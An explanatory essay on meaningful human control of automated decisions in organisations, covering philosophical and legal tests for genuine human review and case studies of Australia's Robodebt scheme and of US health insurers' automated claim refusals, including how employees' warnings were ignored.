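# Meaningful human control of automated decisions in organisations, and how employees detect and escalate them

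## What it means for a person to control an automated decision

Meaningful human control means that people can understand, change and stop an automated process, and that someone is answerable for its results. The phrase began in arguments about weapons that pick their own targets. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators now apply it, or similar terms, to the software organisations use to make decisions about insurance claims, debts, job applications and pay. Such software often produces automated decisions, meaning outcomes that affect someone and take effect before any person has weighed the case. Many organisations put an employee between the software and the outcome, but it can be hard to tell from outside whether that employee controls anything.

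In a hypothetical case, a customer asks an online shop to refund £60 for a kettle that arrived cracked, and attaches a photograph. The shop's software compares the claim with her earlier returns, scores it as probable fraud and recommends refusal. A clerk with several hundred recommendations in the queue approves the refusal without opening the file, and the shop tells the customer that a member of staff has reviewed her claim.

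The refusal was an automated decision, even though it formally required the clerk's click, because the clerk would have clicked the same way whatever the photograph showed. Human approval without real consideration of the case is called rubber-stamping. Who is responsible for the refusal is a separate question. A manager bought the software and set the length of the queue, and an engineer chose the score at which a claim counts as fraud. Either may bear more of the responsibility than the clerk.

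### From weapons to offices

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems. By 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, as Liu and Xu (2025) recount in *Human-controllable AI*. The group's principle was that humans, not computers, should control decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Liu and Xu find that people widely agree on the ideal but have no accepted definition of it. The United States has objected that the term is subjective and vague.

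Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory. They began by observing that a person can be present in a process, and even cause its outcome, without controlling it. The person may have too little information or too few options, as when the whole job is to press a button each time a light comes on. The person may also misjudge what the system can do.

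Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for a better account of control in the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. If an agoraphobic man sees every reason to help a stranger in the street but cannot leave the house, the mechanism behind his behaviour does not respond to reasons. Someone who acts under brainwashing is moved by a mechanism that is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this account to the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures through which an organisation acts, and derived two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet.

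One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate a person from the effect. Tracking concerns what would have happened had the facts been different. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without making mistakes, but did so by relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. In the refund case, the relevant fact is whether the kettle arrived broken. The shop's process tracks that fact if, across a wide range of customers, the shop would pay when the kettle was broken and refuse when it was not. A score that counts earlier returns can be right most of the time and still fail this condition, because a customer with many returns would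 be refused whether or not the kettle was broken. The two philosophers do not require perfection and accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

Tracking does not specify whose reasons count. They may be a designer's, a manager's or a legislator's, and they may be bad. If, to gain an advantage, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the commander controls the weapon and is guilty of what it does. Similarly, a shop could set its software to refuse valid claims from customers who seldom complain. That would be wrong even though people controlled the software, so evidence of human control does not show that a system is acceptable.

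The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, in which the driver can no longer drive responsibly but the responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink.

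The same person must have both kinds of understanding, and an organisation can fail to meet this condition without anyone being dishonest. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take the moral decisions, and commanders who accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets the condition, which creates a "responsibility gap". At the shop, the engineer knows that the score ignores photographs but assumes that the clerks look at them, while the manager accepts responsibility for refusals but assumes that the software takes the photographs into account.

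They also conclude from tracing that people who work with such systems have a duty to check, before relying on one, whether it will let them do what they ought to do. Designers, in turn, must not make that check impossible or unduly hard. If the shop's screen gives the clerk no way to open the photograph, much of the blame shifts from the clerk to the designers.

The weapons literature is divided on whether control requires a person to approve every case. Some writers insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. Others think it is enough for commanders to follow a proper procedure when they choose to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people can exercise control at a distance in time and space, but doubt that existing procedures give commanders the understanding they would need. Data protection law is stricter about individual decisions.

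### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers usually describe the human role by its position relative to the loop. In the common usage, as given in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a human *in the loop* takes an active part in the process as it runs, and a human *on the loop* supervises and intervenes when necessary. With the human *out of the loop*, the system runs without direct intervention.

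These labels reveal little about how much influence a person has, so Chiodo and colleagues propose a finer test. They model the process as an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, which here means a computation that can pause to query a person. A query counts as a "real query" only if different answers, other than "stop", can lead to different outputs. If there are no real queries, the person can only let the process run or halt it, which they call trivial monitoring. If there is a single real query at the end and its answer becomes the output, the person performs an endpoint action. If there is more than one, the person and the computation produce the output together, which they call involved interaction. A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject allows trivial monitoring, and one that offers several routes allows an endpoint action. If the driver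 also sets the departure time and the stops along the way, the interaction is involved.

The test concerns what a design allows people to do, which can differ from what they do in practice. A clerk whose screen offers "refund", "part refund" and "refuse" has a real choice by design, but with several hundred cases in the queue, the clerk may just accept the system's recommendations.

A person assigned to supervise an automated system can have little control over it. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel, supposedly ready to take over. Chiodo and colleagues report that the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, misclassified her repeatedly, and warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator was looking down, allegedly at a phone. Criminal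 and civil liability fell on the operator, not the company. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system they could barely affect.

They list fatigue, late warnings and automation bias among the causes of such failures. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It differs from rubber-stamping, where a clerk never opens the file and may have no time to do so. A clerk with automation bias opens the file, sees the crack in the photograph and still refuses the refund because the fraud score is high. A shorter queue would help the clerk who has no time, but it might not help the one who trusts the score over the photograph.

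Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, used the term quasi-automation for systems that include humans only as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated process. In one of Wagner's cases, border police officers receive a list of passengers whom an algorithm has flagged. Officers can in theory ignore the list, but Wagner argues that in practice they search everyone on it, partly because the searches also test the algorithm, and that they are personally liable for mistakes. The evidence for this is thin, since it rests partly on conversations with people who know the system. There is better evidence that officers work under time pressure, as the EU's border agency put the average time for judging a traveller at 12 seconds.

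Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation:

- The reviewer has little time for each case.
- The reviewer lacks the qualifications for the task.
- The reviewer carries heavy legal liability if something goes wrong.
- The employer gives little support for stressful or tiring work.
- The reviewer has to adapt to the system, when the system should serve the reviewer.
- The reviewer cannot see all the relevant information.
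- The reviewer lacks the authority to change the outcome, or hardly ever uses it.

The last sign is the override rate, the share of machine outputs that human reviewers change or reject. It is the easiest sign to measure, and many organisations could calculate it from their own logs. A low rate is weak evidence by itself, because reviewers of an accurate system rarely have reason to disagree. It is stronger evidence when other sources, such as successful appeals, show that the system often errs.

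Wagner's larger worry was that a company might avoid the special legal rules for automated decisions by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. Those rules apply only where no human takes part.

### The legal test

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the exceptions as contractual necessity, authorisation by law and explicit consent. Since 5 February 2026, UK law has instead permitted such decisions in general, subject to safeguards, with a stricter rule for those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) describes this as a change from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework.

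In both systems, the rules depend heavily on whether a decision is "solely" automated. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK has put this idea into statute. Under Article 22A of the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision has a significant effect, the organisation must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

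Meaningful human involvement is a narrower idea than meaningful human control. It concerns one decision at a time, and whether a person with authority, competence and information really considered that decision before it took effect. The statute does not spell out what such consideration requires, beyond an instruction to take account of how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, filled in the detail in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human reviewer should:

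- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

The ICO does not present these criteria as exhaustive, and it expects reviewers to apply them to every decision they make about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement. The ICO wants organisations to record how the reviewer took part.

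In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This counts as meaningful involvement. There is no meaningful involvement when an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift without anyone reviewing the result, or when a bank's software sets a credit limit and staff look at the case only if the customer challenges it. Some automatic outcomes fall outside the rules because the software only applies a simple rule that a human has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts.

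The refund clerk may well have the authority to change the outcome, but does not meet the criteria on reviewing decisions and considering the data. Opening one file in twenty would meet those criteria only for that one customer. Sampling can still show a manager that the fraud score is going wrong, so it helps people control the process even though it cannot involve them in each decision. Conversely, clerks might read every file carefully and correct each bad recommendation while nobody has the power to change the faulty software.

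The criteria are still a draft, and their wording may change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026). In mid-November, the Information Commission's Office's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator had also called for evidence on AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little or no human input between them. That evidence will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The statutory phrase "no meaningful human involvement" already binds organisations, but they can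 misjudge whether it applies to their decisions. The ICO found that many employers described recruitment tools as only supporting decisions when often no person was meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

### Passing the concern on

The employees who operate the system are often best placed to notice such a mismatch. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with the power to investigate, correct or stop the process. A clerk who is concerned about unread files escalates by telling the manager who can suspend the fraud score, not by complaining to a colleague. Escalation can also close the kind of responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, because a person who accepts responsibility for the system's effects learns about its limits.

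The law protects employees from some of the risks of speaking up. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that an employer is legally forbidden to punish someone for making. Whether an escalation qualifies depends largely on the country, the subject of the report and who receives it.

A clerk who reports rubber-stamping also admits to approving files unread. Wagner points to a 2014 EU regulation on reporting civil aviation incidents, which addresses the same problem. It calls for a "just culture" in which front-line staff are not punished for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable.

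## Robodebt: frontline staff who saw the error and were not heard

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian government scheme that used software to claim back supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to *Part A* of the Australian Public Service Commission's later inquiry into officials' conduct. The software estimated people's fortnightly earnings from annual tax records, and many of its estimates were wrong. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

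Staff who worked on the scheme recognised the error within its first year, and officials responsible for welfare law had objected before it started. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, traced what happened to their warnings. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, devised the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and legislation.

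### How the software raised a debt

Human Services had compared its records with tax records for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the commission's overview of how that work changed. Under the old process, a mismatch was a reason to review a file. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department considered raising a debt only after these steps.

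Under Robodebt, a mismatch could become a debt without any of those checks:

1. Human Services obtained from the tax office the income that each employer had reported for a person in a financial year.
2. Software compared this figure with the income the person had declared while on benefits.
3. If the two differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to explain the difference online.
4. If the person did not reply, gave no acceptable explanation or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had stated.
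5. Where the averaged income for a fortnight was high enough to reduce the benefit, the software treated the difference as an overpayment and raised a debt, to which the department could add a 10 per cent penalty.

The law based each payment on what the person actually earned in that fortnight. Officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and often with the person's agreement that it matched their real income. Robodebt applied it to anyone who did not supply better evidence.

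The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Human Services deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters and told compliance officers to direct people to the website. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. According to the commission's overview on barnoldlaw, staff applied the new rule by hand from 2015, and the online version opened to a small group in July 2016. After the full launch that September, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

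Robodebt used rule-based software, which applied rules that people had written. It did not use machine learning, in which a system derives its own rules from data.

### A debt that did not exist

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight to someone with no other income, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $100 a fortnight. A woman works from July to December, earning $1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights and correctly declares no income. She receives $6,500 in benefits and is entitled to all of it.

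Her employer reports earnings of $20,800 and gives the whole financial year as the period. The software divides $20,800 by 26 and treats her as having earned $800 in every fortnight. Earnings of $800 are $700 above the free allowance and would have cut her benefit by $350, to $150. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $350 for each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. The debt comes to $4,550, and the penalty raises it to $5,005, although she owes nothing.

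If she truthfully confirmed in answer to the letter that she had earned $20,800 that year, her answer would trigger the averaging and she could still get the debt. If her employer had stated the exact dates of the job, the software would have spread the money over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt, but employers only had to give the financial year. Without those dates, she would need evidence of when she earned the money, possibly from five years earlier, though Human Services had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months.

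Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and Human Services knew before the launch how rarely that applied. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated manually, and just over 95 per cent of them differed, according to an official summary of the commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The percentage does not show how many people owed nothing, but the method had failed a direct verification, meaning a check against evidence that did not come from the method.

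### Objections before the launch

The idea came from Human Services' compliance branch, which was under pressure to carry out more reviews. Tenille Collins, an assistant director there, had reservations in 2014 because the proposal was going ahead without being tested with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Collins's director, Jayson Ryman, shared these reservations but felt he had no time to act on them. The commission concluded that a perceived need to "just get it done" left such concerns unspoken or unheard.

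Officials at Social Services had stronger grounds for objecting. In late 2014 the department's own lawyers advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director, wrote that the method was "flawed" because the law required officials to assess income fortnightly. In January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, an acting group manager, strongly advised his deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, against the proposal. Wilson was also concerned, and on 20 January her department sent its objections to Human Services.

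The objections reached Mark Withnell, the general manager whose area was developing the proposal. According to the summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, he passed them to the compliance branch with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". Ryman drafted an answer, so the people who had devised the scheme were also judging the legal case against it. Withnell, Ryman and another manager, Scott Britton, later accepted that the draft did not sensibly respond to the legal advice. Withnell does not appear to have sent it. He removed the words "averaging", "smoothing" and "apportioning" from the draft brief for ministers, along with the statement that the law would have to change.

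Editing weakened the warning at Social Services as well. Murray Kimber, a branch manager, drafted an email stating that the proposal "fundamentally changes the assessment of income within the social security system", but Macdonald reports that the language was later toned down. The brief that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed on 20 February mentioned a need for legislative change but did not make clear that averaging was the reason.

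By March, the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee stated that the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how Human Services assessed income. A careful reader of both the proposal and the earlier brief could have doubted this from the numbers. Human Services still planned to review the same 866,857 discrepancies and expected gross savings of $1.1 billion, down from $1.2 billion in the earlier brief. If it had dropped averaging, the savings should have fallen much further. The commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the proposal had fundamentally changed. It concluded that Wilson had avoided enquiring too closely because Human Services was resisting her department's advice and the minister wanted the proposal to proceed.

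A trial in mid-2015 gave Human Services another chance to stop. The department wrote to 2,600 people in two groups, and about 60 per cent did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. This suggested that most reviews under the full scheme would end in averaging. Staff drafted a brief on the trial for the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, its most senior official. According to a November email, Withnell had advised that the brief would not go to her. The commission could not tell whether Campbell heard the results orally or whether her staff were afraid to give her bad news.

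### Warnings from people who handled the cases

Colleen Taylor was a compliance officer in Queensland who knew the old process well. In early 2016, while staff were still applying the new rule by hand, she saw that it did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy, and that officers had to raise debts even when they had evidence that none existed. She wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk for compliance staff that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", and described this as being asked to commit fraud. She then raised the problem with her assistant director and director. The online system opened that July with averaging still in place.

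Unlike a clerk who approves refusals without opening the file, Taylor was looking at the evidence, but her instructions did not let her act on it. Wagner lists a reviewer's lack of authority to change the outcome as one sign that human review is only nominal, and Taylor lacked that authority even before the department removed staff from the process.

On 25 January 2017, when newspapers were full of stories about false debts, Campbell emailed all staff to say that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor replied directly. According to The Canberra Times, she introduced herself as a loyal employee who had only ever raised concerns in-house, and told Campbell that she was "being misled". Senior officials met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change.

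The commission concluded that Campbell, the head of the department, had known since early 2015 that the scheme would use averaging, though Taylor had assumed she did not know. It also concluded that Campbell had stayed silent although she knew that the Cabinet proposal was misleading. Campbell described her failure to correct it as an oversight. If the commission is right, Taylor's message reached the person who could stop the scheme but contained little that was new to her. The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns, and The Northern Daily Leader summarises its wider finding as a lack of interest in hearing about problems, whoever raised them.

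Luke Baker, an authorised review officer from 2014 to 2017, also noticed the fault. The debt team had previously explained each debt to him. Under Robodebt he received no explanation, and he told the commission that he could find "no rationale" for the amounts, according to InDaily's *Centrelink robodebt decisions ‘bizarre, magical’* (2023). Centrelink did not train staff to review decisions made by averaging. Each time he and his colleagues raised concerns, senior staff told them that the system was "working as intended".

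That was true in a narrow sense, since the software was dividing annual income evenly, as its designers intended. But Baker was asking whether people owed the money, and software can work as specified and still produce false debts if the specification is wrong.

Baker's colleagues also doubted the totals. Managers had told them in 2015 that the new system would recover billions, and they wondered how people could owe so much. Their suspicion was sound because, as the commission pointed out, a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and the about 20,000 files reviewed each year under the old process had probably already yielded most of the recoverable money.

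Another employee, whom the commission called Ms Smith, had worked for Centrelink for more than 20 years. After helping several distressed customers, she told more senior managers that the department might be generating false debts. The department formally cautioned her and reminded her of the public service code of conduct. It also stopped her from serving customers with debt problems, which cut her off from the kind of cases in which she had noticed the fault.

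In January 2017 a Centrelink worker took similar concerns to a journalist, according to the commission's account reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The worker described five errors, including income that the system counted twice because it had misidentified an employer. The worker also revealed that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people or employers had already supplied. Less than 15 minutes after learning of the allegations, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, dictated comments for the journalist that did not address the incorrect debts. The same day he asked Campbell, the head of the department concerned, to call him about the allegations.

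Many of these accounts come from people who chose to speak to an inquiry, and the commission did not assume that their experience was universal. Other evidence supports their accounts, however. The public service union wrote to ministers and executives from early 2017 and received little meaningful response. Johnson (2023) reported that anonymous staff told the commission that they and their managers had known the debt recovery was illegal. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024) reported that a separate inquiry into officials' conduct found that employees had felt unable to raise risks because senior leaders were intimidating, and that colleagues often saw criticism as delaying government policy.

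The department's targets help to explain why staff were not heard. Its managers measured success by the number of completed reviews and the money saved. Throughout 2016 they reported those figures to the minister but left staff concerns and system faults out of the briefings. The government had budgeted for $4.772 billion in savings, but the scheme saved an estimated $406 million and cost $971 million to run and unwind.

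### A manual step that left the rule in place

In early 2017 Human Services put a person back into the process by adding a manual step before the software could calculate a debt by averaging. The commission saw this as a tacit admission that some staff concerns were valid, although the department had publicly dismissed the worker's allegations as "incorrect".

The new step did not make the debts lawful, because the department kept using averaging. In the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20, between about 52 and 66 per cent of debt calculations still involved averaging. Most of the reviews also took place after the change. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews in the first online phase and about 929,000 in the two later ones. Restoring a human step does little for the people affected if the person doing it has to apply the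 same faulty rule.

Officials now defended averaging as a "last resort", used only after people had had a chance to correct the figures. But a failure to respond does not show what someone earned in a given fortnight, and the 2015 trial had already shown that most people would not respond. The defence still persuaded the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who independently investigates complaints about government and opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for it, the department supplied it with new advice that supported averaging, and said that Human Services had adjusted the process since the 2014 advice. The commission found that explanation false, because the chance to correct the figures had been part of the plan from the start. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman accepted that the system followed the law, and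 ministers cited the report against critics for the next two years.

Meanwhile, people who appealed were winning. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. Human Services did not appeal the ruling. It corrected individual cases as the tribunal directed but kept averaging for everyone else. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish such rulings.

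Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, came close to forcing the department to address the scheme's legality. She had doubted that it was legal since early 2017 and asked for permission to seek outside legal advice, which the department refused. In 2018, after Carney had published an article on the subject, a manager agreed. The law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft in August, advising that the department could not determine entitlement by averaging. Lumley reminded her managers about it in September and December, and gave her branch manager a folder containing every relevant legal opinion and a chronology. The department paid the firm's invoice but never had the advice finalised, and the commission accepted that more senior officials had not heard of it. Although the warning was in writing, came from outside experts and was followed up by a persistent employee, it went no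 further than one manager. The commission thought that this manager may have hesitated because the advice would be highly problematic for Campbell, who by then headed Social Services.

Two court cases ended the scheme. When a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, took the government to court, it sought the opinion of its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General. In September 2019 he advised that averaged tax data could not by itself establish a debt. The government settled a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, with a court declaration to the same effect, and announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts from averaged data alone. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

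### What changes when the software is only a rule

Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, noted that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". That made its error easier to detect. Anyone with a set of payslips could reproduce the calculation and find the mistake, and Taylor could describe it in a sentence. A machine-learning model that scores people for fraud may have no single wrong line of code, so an employee who suspects a fault may have to compare many of the model's outputs with independent evidence to find it.

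A simple rule can still be obscure to the people it affects. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not follow it, and Baker could not reconstruct it from the files he received. Senior officials had a clear legal objection before the launch, and the department's own figures showed that averaging disagreed with manual calculation, so difficulty understanding the technology does not explain why the warnings failed. A more complex model would have made the evidence easier for officials to dispute, and they would have been no more willing to consider it.

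### The findings and the response

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the first online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). The commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It also said that people affected should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language how their automation works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Finally, it proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for fairness and other effects.

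These measures would mostly help outsiders find a fault. Two other recommendations are that Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, should genuinely consult frontline employees when it designs new programmes, and that its managers should have a process for reviewing and answering staff feedback. Such a process might have obliged someone to give Taylor a reasoned reply in 2016. It would have helped less in 2017, when her warning went to the official who was defending the scheme.

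In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. It committed to developing the legal framework for automated decisions and to seeking regular feedback from frontline staff. By March 2026 it had implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Under the budget changes, new proposals must attach any legal advice on whether the law must change, which would have made the 2015 edits much harder to hide. The Commission's statement does not cover the promised framework for automated decisions.

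Inquiries also made findings against individual officials. The conduct inquiry found in 2024 that Campbell, her successor Renée Leon and ten unnamed public servants had breached the public service code, SBS reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Wilson, who had received the warning from Whitecross and shared his concern, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key statements made during its investigation were inadmissible in court and the remaining evidence was insufficient for a criminal case.

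## Health insurance claims refused with a doctor's signature

After the Australian government added a manual step to Robodebt, staff still applied the same faulty rule. American health insurance has a stronger safeguard on paper. In many states, an insurer that wants to refuse a claim on medical grounds must first have one of its own doctors, called a medical director, review it. In 2023 reporters published evidence that doctors working for two of the largest insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, were signing refusals that software had in effect already decided. Both companies deny this, and the main lawsuits have not yet reached trial.

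### Cigna's batches

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor living in Maryland, had a $350 blood test for persistent bone pain, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna wrote that it would not pay because the test was not "medically necessary". The letter bore the signature of a medical director, Cheryl Dopke, and its vague wording made him suspect that she had given his case little thought. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that his was one of roughly 60,000 claims she had refused in a single month.

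Cigna called the system PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It used a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepted each test or treatment. When a bill arrived, software compared the procedure with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director. Former employees said the directors signed refusals in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 of them.

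Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. Reviewing each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of refusals also suggests that doctors spent little time on each claim. An internal scorecard listed 121,000 claims for Dopke in January and February 2022. Former Cigna doctors said the scorecard counted refusals, and the company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. If Dopke had worked eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. In that time a doctor might confirm that two codes do not match, which the software had already established, but could not read the history that might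 explain why the patient needed the test.

According to Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the system's development, Cigna wanted it because an ordinary refusal went through a nurse and then a medical director, and could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Paying small bills was cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. The company had estimated in a presentation that this would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. An ordinary review would probably have cost more than that, so the refusals saved money only if nobody carried out such a review.

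The refusals may still have been medically correct. Muney said that the list screened out care that patients did not need or that might harm them. But a refusal that no doctor considered would still be an automated decision, and the patient would have received a letter implying otherwise.

### A forecast that became a target

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth managed patients' care after hospital stays for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the company in four 2023 articles, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

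The naviHealth tool nH Predict forecast how long a patient would need to stay in a nursing home by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, the forecast was 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the seventeenth day, when she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

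Case managers, many of them nurses or therapists, ran the tool and assembled the medical records. They either asked for a longer stay or recommended that the insurer stop paying. A naviHealth physician made the final decision. In 2022 the company set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3 per cent of the forecast number of days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 per cent.

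The target applied to the patients' combined days. If the tool allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay no more than 101. If one of them then needed five extra days of intravenous antibiotics, the other nine would have to leave four days early between them to meet the target, whatever their condition.

A good case manager could also miss the target by chance. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but each patient's real need typically differs from the forecast by 30 per cent. For a case manager with 100 such patients, the total would typically vary by about 3 per cent, and would exceed a 1 per cent limit more than a third of the time. Across many thousands of patients, these differences would largely cancel out, so it matters whether the company applied the target to individual case managers. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the target was based on company-wide data,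 was one of several measures, and did not apply to the care of any individual patient. But STAT obtained a document that listed it among one case manager's personal goals for 2023.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said her supervisors held her to the length-of-stay target. The company put her on a performance plan and fired her in spring 2023. She said this was for missing her performance goals, including that target, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. Other former case managers said anyone who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. When employees repeatedly tried to keep patients longer than the forecast, managers asked whether they needed retraining.

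The doctors who signed at Cigna had no time to form a view. With ten minutes per claim and the patient's file, they might have made real decisions. The case managers at naviHealth read records and spoke to patients, so they formed a view, but acting on it could count against them. More time would have helped less there, because a case manager who used it to find more patients in need of longer stays would have moved further from the target.

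The target also makes naviHealth's override rate hard to interpret. A low rate could reflect an accurate tool, automation bias, or the company's limit on departures from the forecast.

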